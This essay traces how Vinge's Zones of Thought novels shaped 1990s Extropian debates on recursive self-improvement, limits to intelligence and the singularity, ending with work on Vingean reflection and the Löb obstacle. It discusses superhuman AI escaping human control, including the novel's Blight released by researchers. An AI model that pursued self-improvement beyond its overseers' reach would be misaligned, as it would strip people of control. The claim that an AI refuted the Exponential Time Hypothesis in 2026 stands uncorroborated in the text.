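Finney mainly argued that something has to prevent a singularity in the story, and that software complexity "may not be a bad choice as a barrier". He noted that the one collapse shown in detail also seems to come from software, as overcomplicated protocols accumulate bugs until the system stalls. He was defending a novelist's choice more than arguing that the barrier is real. But software complexity accounts for several limits at once, an advantage Hanson had partly conceded. In his 2007 talk, Vinge extended the same explanation to nanotechnology and to some of the stagnation in research.

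The argument resumed in April. In a post that Hanson quotes, Wei Dai proposed that Vinge's central assumption was social, and that in the Slow Zone every form of organisation becomes less stable as a civilisation advances. Hanson asked why a solar system couldn't break up into thousands of places with only weak ties between them, since interstellar trade works that way and never makes everyone collapse at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, replied that more efficient organisations will outcompete loose ones where communication is fast. His reply fits Namqem, where efficiency makes the system fragile.

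Hanson's last complaint was that he could not tell which limits Vinge had reasons for and which just made the story easier to write. He suspected that Vinge "doesn't really believe in these limits". He was right about the Zones, which Vinge later described to Blaschke as a "gimmick", and that Vinge expected a singularity. But Vinge took a software barrier seriously as the main alternative, and had said so in Hanson's debate six months earlier.

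### What someone inside could work out

Suppose a Qeng Ho scholar wants to know whether thinking machines are impossible or only very hard to build. Thousands of years of failure on hundreds of worlds show that the problem is not easy. But she should expect the same failures whether a law of physics forbids such machines or building them takes longer than any civilisation lasts, so another thousand years of failure would not help her decide.

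Her own brain is better evidence, because it is a physical object that thinks. She might reasonably conclude that the obstacle to building a thinking machine is design. Vinge's notes to the earlier novel suggest she would be mostly right, since he thought human-level machines could run in the Slow Zone if somebody else had built them. But she would not realise that the difficulty depends on where she is. She also has no such evidence about superhuman minds, because she has never seen one.

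A convincing explanation may not help her either. In 1998 Vinge imagined an analyst in 2050 whose job is to explain why the singularity could never have happened. He was sure that most such analysts would say this had been obvious all along. The Qeng Ho have such an explanation in their old software, and it covers everything they have seen. On the same page, Vinge gave the Zones as an example of a superhuman creation that people might take for "just another force of nature". If they did, even a correct list of physical laws could include a rule that somebody chose.

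Vinge suggested that people in his own time watch how programmers work. If programmers kept building software by deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. The Qeng Ho fit this case, since they are still digging through code after thousands of years. If the most powerful systems came to resemble animals more than machines, and people trusted them anyway, a singularity was probably coming.

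In 2011 Vinge told Gizmodo that "in reality we're all in the Slow Zone". If he meant that no part of the galaxy has more permissive physics, he is still right, but programmers on Earth have now done much of what the novel's people cannot. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing rule by rule, much as in Vinge's second sign. In *A Finite Future*, Walton lists the translation of natural languages among the things that the Qeng Ho will never have, but computers on Earth now do it routinely. OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported. These achievements contradict the novel's premise that software bogs down in its own complexity long before machines can do such work. Faster-than-light travel, molecular assemblers and 500-year lifespans are no closer as a result, and we still don't know whether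 rich civilisations must collapse or whether intelligence has a limit at some higher level.

To discover that their limit depends on place, the novel's characters would have to compare places very far apart. The Beyond is thousands of light-years from human space, and no Qeng Ho ship can travel faster than light. But the OnOff system contains clues. Its star switches off, its only asteroids are solid diamond, and the Spiders find a mineral on their planet that resists gravity. Walton guesses that this mineral came from the Beyond and that the star somehow powers it.

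The Spiders take such things more seriously than the humans do, since they are in the middle of an industrial revolution and have not yet learned to give up. They mistake the Focused translators for artificial intelligences, but only because the humans have used people for work that the Spiders reasonably expect machines to do. A reader commenting on Walton's 2011 essay describes a scene in which Ezr tells Trixia that she is not a machine. She ignores him, then looks up ten or fifteen seconds later and asks in surprise whether that is true. The delay is long enough for a signal to reach the planet, about five light-seconds away, and return, so somebody there has evidently heard him through her and is asking the question. Jonathan Weil, commenting on Reactor's *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008), quotes the Spider scientist Sherkaner Underhill, who pities the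 humans for living in "a cage they can't even see".

After the humans and Spiders defeat Nau, Pham says he will free the Focused on the Emergents' worlds and then look for whoever made the OnOff star's relics. He expects to find them near the galactic centre. Walton calls the book a tragedy because Pham should be going the other way, which only readers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* know.

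## The 1996 argument over whether minds have ceilings

In November 1996, more than two years before Hanson reviewed *A Deepness in the Sky*, members of the Extropians' mailing list argued about whether a superhuman mind could have any limits. They began with Vinge's Powers, but within two weeks they were discussing real machines and whether each improvement in a mind makes the next one easier or harder. The posts are short and most quote the one before, so a reader can follow the argument almost hour by hour.

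### A gimmick or a set of levels

The argument started on 3 November, when Damien Sullivan (1996), in *LIT*, reviewed *The Wild*, a David Zindell novel with enormous computer minds that can pass for gods. He liked much of it but not the mysticism, such as minds that move matter directly. *A Fire Upon the Deep* also breaks the rules of hard science fiction, but Sullivan found this easier to forgive because the Zones are an "explicit gimmick" that lets normal humans exist and see the glory of the Powers, while Zindell's mysticism is there for flavour. Vinge also used the Zones to allow faster-than-light travel, the genre's usual crutch.

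This account of Vinge's purpose is hard to fault, since he said much the same in interviews. It also implies that readers can learn nothing about minds from the Zones, because an author who did not need human characters would not need the Zones either.

Mark Crosby (1996), in *Zones of Thought (was Zindell's _The Wild_)*, replied four days later that he had found a lot more in the Zones than that. He saw them as levels at which any process has to operate. He called these Contest, Context and Content, and matched them to the Transcend, the Beyond and the Unthinking Depths. A Power may enjoy itself at the top level, but it has to sense the world through the middle one, and to change anything physical it has to go down to the bottom, where forces such as gravity act.

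Sullivan said he wasn't sure what Crosby meant, but Crosby's post contains a sensible idea. However intelligent a mind is, it has to act through unintelligent equipment that has its own limits. For example, a general with a perfect plan still has to wait for the lorries. These limits restrict what a mind can do more than what it can think, and Crosby didn't distinguish between the two.

The next day Crosby tried to give the Zones a basis in astronomy. He had stuck two notes from *Science News* into his copy of the novel, one about cold clouds of molecular gas at the fringes of the Milky Way and the other about extreme ultraviolet radiation. This radiation carries a lot of information about the stars, but the thin hydrogen that fills much of the space between them blocks it. Crosby suggested that it might travel more freely on the outskirts of the galaxy. At most this would give observers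 there a better view, and it is hard to see how it would make them more intelligent.

### What a Power could fail to know

On 9 November Eliezer Yudkowsky joined in, irritated by the talk of what Powers can't do. He wrote that the novel was only fiction, and that Vinge could no more write a realistic Power than an amoeba could write a realistic human. He argued that the Zones would not stop a genuine Power and the Blight would not surprise it. Such a Power would not fade after ten years, and it would work out what the Countermeasure was and where to find it without trying. It would also find physics so obvious that it could rewrite the Zones whenever it liked. Yudkowsky did not object to the Zones themselves, which only assume that the universe contains something people don't know about, but he found it ridiculous that there could be something the Powers don't know about.

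It is odd to be sure what a Power would do if no human can imagine one. Yudkowsky could have answered that people can often predict an outcome without being able to predict the method. For example, a beginner knows that a chess master will beat him, even though he can't predict the master's moves. But that reasoning works only where winning is possible, and even the best player can face a position where every move loses. Similarly, whether anything can rewrite the laws of physics depends on what those laws are.

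Michael Lorrey made roughly this objection the next day. He agreed that nobody could portray a real Power, but argued that any intelligence that wants to keep existing in this universe has to obey its laws. If a Power finds an apparent loophole, such as faster-than-light travel, then the loophole is part of those laws too.

Lorrey also argued that a mind can only judge by the information it has. He noted how much disinformation there already was on the internet and expected a galactic network to be worse. He also called information basically worthless if nobody knows whether it is true. That goes too far, since people often act on doubtful reports and do better than they would by guessing.

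His conclusion doesn't need that claim. Intelligence helps a mind learn more from its evidence but cannot supply evidence it never received. For example, a Power that intercepted a message encrypted with the one-time pads in the Skroderiders' cargo would know no more about its contents than Ravna would, unless it also got the pad. So there can be things the Powers don't know, and Old One's mistake about an enemy that had been dormant for billions of years is not ridiculous, even if one would expect a Power to be more careful.

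Crosby returned on 12 November, complaining that Yudkowsky would accept only Powers "ascribed to Omega", presumably the Omega Point, the physicist Frank Tipler's name for an infinite mind at the end of the universe. Anything in between, such as a brain the size of Jupiter, apparently counted as impossible. Crosby thought Powers would have to grow through the levels, like plants on a trellis, rather than simply appear, and might lose things on the way. Yudkowsky had written that Powers would forget nothing people know, and Crosby replied that hardly anyone remembers being an embryo.

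Sullivan replied to Crosby the same day, noting that the novel's Powers are High Beyond civilisations that have been through a singularity. The High Beyonders are already rather strange before then, so he wondered whether "singularity" was a label for something vague that might happen gradually.

The novel gives some support to both sides. A being in it can push the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years, so the Zones are as adjustable for that being as Yudkowsky thought they should be. But Vinge placed the being far above the Powers. Yudkowsky was in effect saying that no mind would stay as low as Old One for long, and he defended that claim next.

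### Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky answered Crosby on the evening of 13 November and cheerfully accepted the charge. He argued that the Powers would be faster and smarter than people, and he saw no reason for them to stop at an intermediate level. A smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings, he wrote, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". This went further than I. J. Good, who had claimed only that the machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

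Robin Hanson replied less than half an hour later. He wrote that whether smarter beings can improve on themselves faster than lesser ones did depends on how the difficulty of getting smarter grows with intelligence. It might grow so fast that smarter beings take longer, and he wrote that people know far too little to rule this out.

Yudkowsky's argument does have this gap. The smarter being is a better inventor, but it also has a harder job, because it has to improve on itself rather than on its makers. If the difficulty rises quickly enough, progress will slow even as the inventors get smarter. Hanson claimed only that nobody knew whether minds have a ceiling or whether progress would slow, which is much easier to defend than a confident answer either way.

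"Everything goes to infinity" also requires both that intelligence increase without limit and that the steps come faster and faster, and either could happen without the other. Intelligence could increase without limit while each step takes twice as long as the last. The steps could also come faster and faster but keep shrinking. If the first step adds one unit of intelligence, the second half a unit, the third a quarter and so on, the total gain never passes two units, however quickly the steps arrive.

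### Finney's plateaus

Hal Finney agreed with Hanson later that night. He expected the law of diminishing returns to apply to superintelligent beings as it does to people, and he didn't think anyone could say whether their greater abilities would outmatch their greater problems. He then suggested that the difficulty might be concentrated at certain points, an idea he took from *Infinity and the Mind*, by the mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker, which he had read years earlier.

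Mathematicians compare infinite sets by pairing off their members. The set of counting numbers is the same size as the set of even numbers, because 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, with nothing left over. Doubling an infinite set therefore makes it no bigger, but taking all its subsets does. A set of three things has eight subsets, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the subsets outnumber the members even when the set is infinite. Suppose somebody claims to pair every counting number with a set of counting numbers, leaving no set out. The numbers that do not belong to the set they are paired with form a set of their own. This set differs from the set paired with 1 in whether it contains 1, from the set paired with 2 in whether it contains 2, and so on, so the pairing leaves it out and the claim is false.

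Finney concluded that anything you can pair with an earlier level is no bigger than that level, and that only a change in the nature of what you are counting leads to a higher one. He thought superintelligences might similarly advance to the limit of what is possible at one level, then need a fundamental breakthrough to reach the next. In his opinion, being smart was "not just a matter of being fast".

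The comparison works well for speed, since a mind that runs twice as fast is rather like an infinite set doubled. It works less well for the breakthroughs. Finney wrote that there is no general rule for understanding the progression, and that he didn't think anybody knew where to go after the counting numbers, the real numbers and the set of all functions. But Cantor's method leads from each of these examples to the next and then on without end, so a mathematician who has understood it needs no further breakthrough. Inaccessible cardinals would have suited his comparison better. These infinities are too large to reach from below, either by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by pooling a smaller number of smaller sets. If the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they cannot prove that such infinities exist, so anyone who wants one has to adopt a new axiom.

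This suggests one possible answer to Yudkowsky's question about why a mind would stop: more of what it is already good at might not help. But it isn't evidence that minds come in levels. Finney's plateaus are also not a ceiling, because nothing he wrote rules out a mind climbing past any number of them.

### Lem's zones of silence

The following day Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, remarked that Finney's plateaus seemed to mirror *Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. Sandberg gave this one sentence, but Lem had developed the idea further than anybody on the list. Golem is a military supercomputer that has lost interest in war and lectures to human audiences. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, it asks its listeners to imagine inflating a human brain like a balloon. The brain's IQ rises to 200, 300 and 400, until it enters a "zone of silence", as a balloon disappears into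 cloud. Inside the zone, its existing functions fail before it can work as the stronger mind it may become. Natural selection cannot carry a species across, because the individuals on the way would be too impaired to survive. Above the first zone are a second and a third, and Golem doesn't know how many there are in all.

Golem got through one zone by dividing itself in two, so that one part could rebuild the other. It had a rescue routine in reserve, but realised afterwards that the routine could not have worked and that it had been lucky. Its predecessor, Golem XIII, took a different route, went higher and got stuck there, and its builders diagnosed a "schizophrenic defect". A machine called Honest Annie is one zone above Golem and has almost stopped talking.

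Several paths lead through each zone to different kinds of mind, some of which can never climb further. Golem compares these to insects, which evolved external skeletons and have since produced a huge number of species without ever escaping that constraint. Sandberg singled out this part of the book when he described the climb as a series of choices between mutually exclusive forms of superintelligence.

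Lem's book has a better answer than Finney's to why a mind would stop halfway, though nobody on the list used it to answer Yudkowsky directly. The next step may destroy the mind, and it cannot find out beforehand which steps are safe, because it gains the means of judging a step only after taking it. Golem compares this to a club whose entrance fee is always more than the candidate has. A cautious superintelligence might stay where it is for a very long time, as Golem has.

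Golem says this can be demonstrated precisely, and hints at something like Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. It never gives the demonstration, and Gödel's theorem does not supply one. It is sometimes possible to make something better than yourself without fully understanding it. Programmers have written chess programs that beat them, and natural selection, which involves no understanding, produced human beings. The danger also seems exaggerated for a machine. Golem says the process is partly irreversible, but a mind that runs as a program could presumably keep a backup and try the dangerous step on a copy.

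### Infinity in four years

On 16 November, in another thread, Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that computer power doubles every two years, which he then refined to every two subjective years. He concluded that it would go to infinity four years after "computer researchers reach human equivalence". He called this recursive Moore's Law and thought it would outrun any task, however the task scales up, without any increase in smartness.

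While people design computers, two years of work take two years. But once the researchers are programs running on the machines they improve, a faster machine makes them think faster. They take two calendar years over the first doubling. After that they think twice as fast, so their next two years of thought take one calendar year, the two after that take half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

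Each doubling uses up half the remaining time. After ten doublings, the computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, with about 34 hours left. After twenty, they are a million times as fast, with two minutes left.

The researchers live through two subjective years for every doubling, and the doublings never end, so they have unlimited time to think before the four years are up. On this argument, Hanson's question about how hard it is to get smarter doesn't matter, because researchers with unlimited time can finish any task that takes a finite amount of it.

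But then Hanson's question applies to getting faster. Yudkowsky took it for granted that every doubling needs the same two years of thought as the one before. Nobody on the list put numbers on the alternative, so the model that follows is only an illustration, and neither man proposed it. Suppose each doubling takes c times as much thought as the last. The first takes 2 years of thought, the second 2c and the third 2c², while the researchers' speed doubles each time. For c below 2, the calendar time adds up to

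2 + 2(c/2) + 2(c/2)² + ... = 4/(2 − c) years.

| c | First four doublings, in years | Ten doublings | Infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.0 years | After 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years | After 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | Never |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | 67 years | Never |

The first row is Yudkowsky's argument, in which speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much thought as the last, that happens after eight years. It takes 40 years when c is 1.9 and 400 when c is 1.99. At 2, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and Moore's Law continues unchanged. Above 2, progress slows, and smarter or faster researchers take longer over each step, as Hanson had said they might. By setting c at 1, Yudkowsky assumed the point in dispute, that later doublings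 take no more thought than earlier ones.

Hanson answered the next day that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument that it doubles every two subjective years.

William Kitchen thought intelligent machines might shorten the doubling time for computers, but he expected it would still be constant. Chip designers already used computers to lay out, check and simulate circuits, and the number of designers had grown considerably. The total intelligence going into computer design had therefore been rising for decades, yet the doubling time had stayed much the same.

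His evidence suggests that c is above 1, but his forecast requires it to be 2. If the designers' combined effort had grown by a fifth with each doubling of computing power, c would be 1.2, and computing power would become infinite after five years instead of four. His steady curve requires effort to have doubled every time computing power did, which means growing about a thousandfold over ten doublings. Kitchen gave no figures, and that much growth seems a lot to expect from design software and recruitment.

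### Limits on hardware

The physical limits that Lorrey had raised a week earlier also apply to recursive Moore's Law. A computer with finite matter and signals no faster than light cannot be infinitely fast. Eugene Leitl argued that hardware was already close to saturation and that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. He expected a jump when massively parallel machines became common, then a limit on the optical process that prints circuits onto chips, then a wait for nanotechnology. But on the same morning Lorrey defended Moore's Law as running on schedule and corrected the doubling time to 18 months, which would shorten the time to Yudkowsky's infinity to three years. Computers have become vastly faster since 1996, so Leitl was much too early, but he was right that no single chip technology can keep doubling indefinitely.

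Manufacturing is a less obvious limit. Suppose the researchers think a million times faster than people, but a new generation of chips takes three months to build. Each doubling would then take at least three months. Computer power could grow sixteenfold every year, but it would never become infinite. Any fixed delay, however short, has this effect.

### The case for Yudkowsky's reply

Kitchen defended Yudkowsky against Hanson's first point. He wrote that the scenario begins with machines about as intelligent as people, so speed alone could bring about the singularity even if their intelligence never improved in any other way. He is right if a singularity means only change too fast for people to follow. But Yudkowsky was defending the claim that everything goes to infinity, and Finney had argued that speed isn't the only thing that matters. On one of Finney's plateaus, a mind with unlimited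 time would do everything possible at that level, but it might be unable to think of the breakthrough it needed to leave. Vinge had raised the same doubt about a dog's mind running at very high speed.

The best rejoinder is that the scenario was deliberately modest. In 1998 Yudkowsky conceded that it was not plausible as it stood, but pointed out that it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence beyond speed. He called it "a least-case argument", a phrase Hanson quoted back to him.

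The same model can show how much this helps. Suppose each new generation of researchers is twice as fast and gets 50% more out of each hour of thought. Output then triples with each generation, so progress accelerates for any c below 3, rather than only below 2. At c = 2.5, where progress slowed down before, the total time is now 12 years.

Yudkowsky also has a good answer to the objection about hardware, because he does not need infinity to make his case against intermediate levels. At c = 1.5, computers become a thousand times faster in seven and a half years. If a physical limit stopped them after twenty doublings instead of ten, they would still be a million times faster than at the start, and people would hardly notice the ceiling.

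Yudkowsky's least case is a weaker answer to Hanson because it is optimistic about the work that each doubling takes, and a least case should be pessimistic about everything. Gains in the quality of thought could also get harder to find, so including them in the model adds another quantity that nobody in 1996 could estimate.

### Measuring the difficulty

Yudkowsky later made Hanson's question central to his own work on the subject. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he proposed that each side write down a curve for the return on investment in intelligence and state which curves it thinks history has already ruled out. His suggested evidence included the evolution of early humans, Moore's Law and the improvement of chess programs.

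Economists have since put Hanson's condition into growth models. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat research as a network of sectors that use one another's discoveries. Automating research strengthens two feedback loops. Progress in one sector speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas, which correspond to c in the illustrative model. Nobody in the thread had considered money as a source of growth. In the economists' simple simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years.

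That moves the burden of proof a long way from where Hanson left it, but the result still depends on whether self-improvement outpaces the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that researchers must also be able to substitute thought for computing power. If every idea needs a large experiment to test it, a million faster researchers will have to wait for the same machines, much as they would for new chips. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if tasks are automated quickly enough.

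### Whether people are already at the top level

In December, arguing again with Yudkowsky, Sullivan gave a reason why people might already be on the last of Finney's plateaus. He borrowed three imaginary programming languages from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A BLooP program must set the number of repetitions before it starts a loop. A FLooP program can keep repeating until a condition is met, which makes FLooP as powerful as a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any other computer's program. As far as anyone knows, no step-by-step procedure can do anything that a FLooP program cannot, but a mind limited to BLooP that noticed the jump to FLooP might well expect another, to a still more powerful GLooP. Sullivan thought that Yudkowsky was extrapolating in the same way, even though the curve of intelligence "could plateau at some universal point".

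If people are on FLooP's level, Powers would be vastly better at inventing things, but people could in theory still understand the inventions afterwards. Yudkowsky replied that the equivalence was irrelevant in practice, because Powers would think in basic concepts that human brains could simulate only through billions of years of labour. Sullivan took this as a concession. If people could simulate a Power at all, however slowly, their relation to it would be unlike a dog's relation to people, since a dog would not have a human thought even after a billion years of thinking.

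Hanson's objection was about the pace of improvement and Lorrey's was about physics and information, so this is the only argument in the exchange for a ceiling on the kind of thought a mind can have. It fits badly with Barak Pearlmutter's theory of the Zones, in which the Transcend is such a GLooP.

The doubtful step is from simulating a mind to understanding it. Somebody who worked through a Power's program with pencil and paper would eventually write down all its thoughts but might understand none of them, as a typesetter can set a book in a language he doesn't read. Sullivan did not say how the understanding would come about. He admitted that he couldn't be sure he was right, but he didn't see how Yudkowsky could be so sure either.

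## What early singularitarians took from the novels

The Zones novels gave early singularitarians some favourite words and a handful of illustrations, but very few arguments. When Sullivan and Yudkowsky argued about Powers in December 1996, they meant minds that people might really create, and neither explained the word. Borrowing a word is weak evidence of influence. Borrowing an argument is stronger evidence, and a change in belief is stronger still. Yudkowsky, who used the novels' words a great deal and went on to write down the movement's principles, credited his own conversion to another of Vinge's books.

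### Powers and the Transcend

Yudkowsky dismissed *A Fire Upon the Deep* as only fiction, but four days later he predicted in the same thread how the Powers would think in the real future. The following week, in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity", which he hoped would drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human".

In a December post that quotes the essay, Yudkowsky defined a "Perceptual Transcend" as a step after which everything a mind could previously comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything it could previously invent becomes obvious. Ideas that one generation has to assemble from simpler parts serve as simple parts for the next. He thought that a mind one such step beyond ours would take in all human knowledge at once, as people now take in a picture. He also compared the difference between inventing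 an idea and comprehending it to the difference between P and NP, the year before Pearlmutter used complexity classes to explain the Zones. Unlike Pearlmutter, who was describing regions of space, Yudkowsky was describing stages in the growth of a mind.

In the novel, the Transcend is a place that a civilisation has to travel to. Yudkowsky had turned it into an event, which *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky 1998) defined more exactly for a "seed AI", a program that improves its own code. More intelligence lets the program write more efficient code, which makes it more intelligent on the same computer. If the gains shrink too quickly, the program stalls at what he called a bottleneck. At the "Transcend Point", each gain is large enough to keep the process going. At the later "Singularity Point", the AI is also improving its hardware. This restates Hanson's question about whether self-improvement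 gets harder faster than the improver gets better. Yudkowsky thought the last serious bottleneck would come before human-level intelligence, when the program had to understand its own architecture, but he said this was just a guess.

The word also names a stage in *The Plan to Singularity*, in a series that starts with a self-optimizing compiler (a program that improves how it translates code into machine instructions). Yudkowsky kept the name from Vinge's novels, which had mapped the singularity onto regions of space, but returned to treating the singularity as something that happens over time.

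Yudkowsky (2000) used Vinge's terms "Power" and "Transcend" in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which set out what a singularitarian was. Under an earlier definition, which he said was not his, a singularitarian only had to advocate the idea that technology would cause a singularity. His own definition required believing that creating greater-than-human intelligence by technology is desirable, and working to bring it about. He listed Powers among the "machinery of Transcendence" and, elsewhere in the document, seems to rank them above ordinary superintelligences. He also insisted that greater intelligence needs better hardware and not just a new outlook on life. A philosophy imported from the Transcend might quadruple people's IQs, he wrote, "but not here". The joke relies on the novel's geography, in which what a mind can do depends on where it is.

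He credited the novel loosely. *Singularity Analysis* describes the Zones as Vinge's way of putting "mortals and Powers in the same story" and quotes Pham's question about whether the big boys have wars. A reader could work out from this where "Powers" came from, but neither passage says the word was borrowed. The *Principles*, by contrast, credits Vinge for the word "singularity" and gives the page number. "Powers" is also an old name for a rank of angels, so that word alone is weak evidence of borrowing, but "the Transcend" is hard to explain without the novel.

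### Zone Barriers

*Singularity Analysis* also contains the clearest case of an idea taken from the Zones and put to general use. Yudkowsky listed sixteen "Zone Barriers", reasons why superhuman minds might leave people alone or preserve the world as it is. He rated each one and usually cited a novel to illustrate it.

| Barrier | What keeps superhuman minds out of human affairs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
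| Leakage | They leave the universe almost at once | Moderate probability |
| The simulation | Our world is a simulation that may not permit a singularity | Slightly plausible |
| Bottlenecks | Progress stalls on the way to superintelligence | Slightly plausible |
| The Embrace of Tides | They prefer to live near neutron stars and black holes | Slightly plausible |
| Zones of Thought | Superhuman thought is possible only at the edge of the galaxy | Not plausible |
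| Basic upper limit | Minds much better than ours cannot exist | Not plausible |

He named the whole category after the Zones but ranked Vinge's own version among its least likely members. He admired its "wonderful audacity" but could not see how it would happen outside science fiction. He considered the Embrace of Tides, from a novel by David Brin, more likely because it does not require a law that prevents thinking elsewhere. That September, Vinge similarly wondered whether superintelligences might like the surface of a neutron star for its higher data rates. He added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our part of the universe, which sounds rather like his later description of the Blight as a bottom feeder.

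Yudkowsky also made up an explanation of the Zones, in case anybody forced him to defend them. Thought requires a substance he called eganite, and the Cloud People, who live at the centre of the galaxy, use nearly all of it. None is left for anyone else in the Unthinking Depths, but more is available further out. Powers disappear after ten years because they have learned to join the Cloud People politely. The Blight was stealing eganite, and the Countermeasure persuaded the Cloud People to smother the Blight or drain the region.

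Yudkowsky's theory is a joke, but it explains more of the plot than most of the serious theories do. It also reverses the meaning of the map by placing the galaxy's greatest mind in the region where human thought fails. Everyone else's intelligence is limited only because that mind has taken what they need, so even Yudkowsky's excuse for limits on intelligence depends on an enormous intelligence.

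In the same document, Yudkowsky seriously discussed limits on intelligence without using the Zones. He was answering Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, who thought that machines would reach human level but doubted that they would quickly go beyond it. Yudkowsky admitted that there was a good case for this view, since people are by and large about equally intelligent, and human level might therefore be the limit for every kind of mind. He replied that genes wire human brains through a process much less intelligent than a person, so the limit on those brains may not apply to a mind that can redesign itself. He still conceded that More could be right.

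### The discussion of September 1998

*Singularity Analysis* grew out of the debate Hanson organised that month. Thirteen people, including Hanson and Yudkowsky, commented on Vinge's idea of the singularity, Vinge answered each of them, and the argument continued on the Extropians' list. Most of it was about Vinge's claim that progress after the arrival of superhuman minds would be harder to understand than any in the past.

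Sullivan repeated his view that a person can in principle follow anything a computer can do, with enough time and paper. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) internal states can produce some output. A person with unlimited time could work through every step of the calculation, but a brain with about 10¹⁴ connections could never picture the whole. This is a good answer to the claim that simulating something is enough to understand it. But it does not show that superhuman minds would be like this, and Yudkowsky himself questioned whether they would use anything so large. He put more weight on short programs so dense that people could read every line and still miss what mattered. He was even inclined to bet that a superintelligence's visible behaviour would follow a few simple rules.

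Hal Finney questioned the argument that people could not understand posthumans because insects cannot understand people. He pointed out that insects may not understand anything, which makes the comparison useless as it stands. He proposed asking instead whether insects predict people as well as they predict the rest of their world, at their own level of detail. On the whole they do. Butterflies flee from large animals, which is the right response to a human with a net, and lice and cockroaches thrive among people. So humans might draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans while missing most of what posthumans think.

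I. J. Good's machines or Vinge's Powers would be a harder test of Finney's argument than cockroaches are. Insects evolved among large animals for millions of years before people arrived, and they kept the instincts that helped them survive. People meeting the first superhuman minds would have no such history. Even the long record kept by the novel's scholars of Applied Theology is not enough against the Blight. Finney did not mention these scholars, though his argument supports much the same policy of predicting what one can from the outside.

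Vinge told the participants that a "prediction horizon", a date beyond which forecasts fail, was part of what he had meant by "singularity". Michael Lorrey then suggested that it was only a horizon, which would recede as people became more intelligent and saw further. Vinge agreed that somebody who became superhuman might see it that way, but he kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. First, people have adapted to past changes with the minds they had, whereas this change would probbe as large as the one from a chimpanzee to a human. Second, "horizon" implies that the traveller is still the same after crossing it. He wrote that a child was once an embryo of four cells, but that it would be odd to say the embryo had merely been enhanced.

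Vinge was less firm about unknowability than many of his readers. Hanson complained that the word had become a mental block, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who told others not to analyse life after the singularity. Vinge replied that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He also liked to speculate, and said he had built the Zones as a playing field for trying out the possibilities. If the singularity came slowly, he thought, such speculation would be a matter of life and death. "Staring into the Singularity", by contrast, set out to explain why discussing life after the singularity was futile. Yudkowsky had taken the idea that the singularity hides what comes after it from Vinge's nonfiction.

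Vinge offered the Slow Zone as a picture of a future without superhuman intelligence, and he considered a failure to manage complex software the second most likely outcome, after a very fast singularity. Yudkowsky said that most of Vinge's stories are about people who enhance their own minds, and that only *A Fire Upon the Deep* has Powers that are pure AI. He thought enhancement was slow enough to write stories about, whereas a pure AI would improve itself so quickly that an author needs "a great big Zone" to keep it away from the characters.

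Sullivan came closest to using the Zones in an argument, though he introduced the comparison as "literary abuse". Civilisations in the High Beyond export goods that nobody lower down can make, even with an understanding of the designs, because conditions there permit more complex organisations. He thought the West, in which he included Japan, did the same. Its people were no better than anybody else, but they could cooperate on a larger scale because they had literacy, dependable contracts and working prices. He concluded that companies were already superhuman in a sense, since no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747. The comparison is imperfect because a poor country can build schools and courts, while nobody in the Slow Zone can change the physics there.

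None of the arguments in the discussion depends on the novel, not even this one. Hanson gave up trying to pin the concept down and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhumans.

### Ideas named after Vinge

Some later ideas are named after Vinge but do not come from the Zones novels. "Vingean reflection" is reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. It addresses a difficulty from his essays, which is that one cannot predict exactly what such an agent will do. Anybody who could predict a better chess player's exact moves could play that well too. An AI that designs a more capable successor therefore has to trust it without knowing what it will do.

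Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares examined this problem in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and must build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's actions in advance because it does not know what they will be. Instead, it would need to establish that any action the successor proves safe is safe. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits when it can do this. If a consistent proof system can establish that its own proof of a statement would make the statement true, then it can already prove the statement. So the AI can trust its successor's proofs only where it could have found a proof itself, unless the successor uses a weaker system. In that case, each successor in a long line would have a weaker system than the one before.

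None of this depends on where an agent is in the galaxy. The researchers who open the archive in *A Fire Upon the Deep* fail at the task because they approve a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict, but the problem exists independently of the novel.

### Page 47

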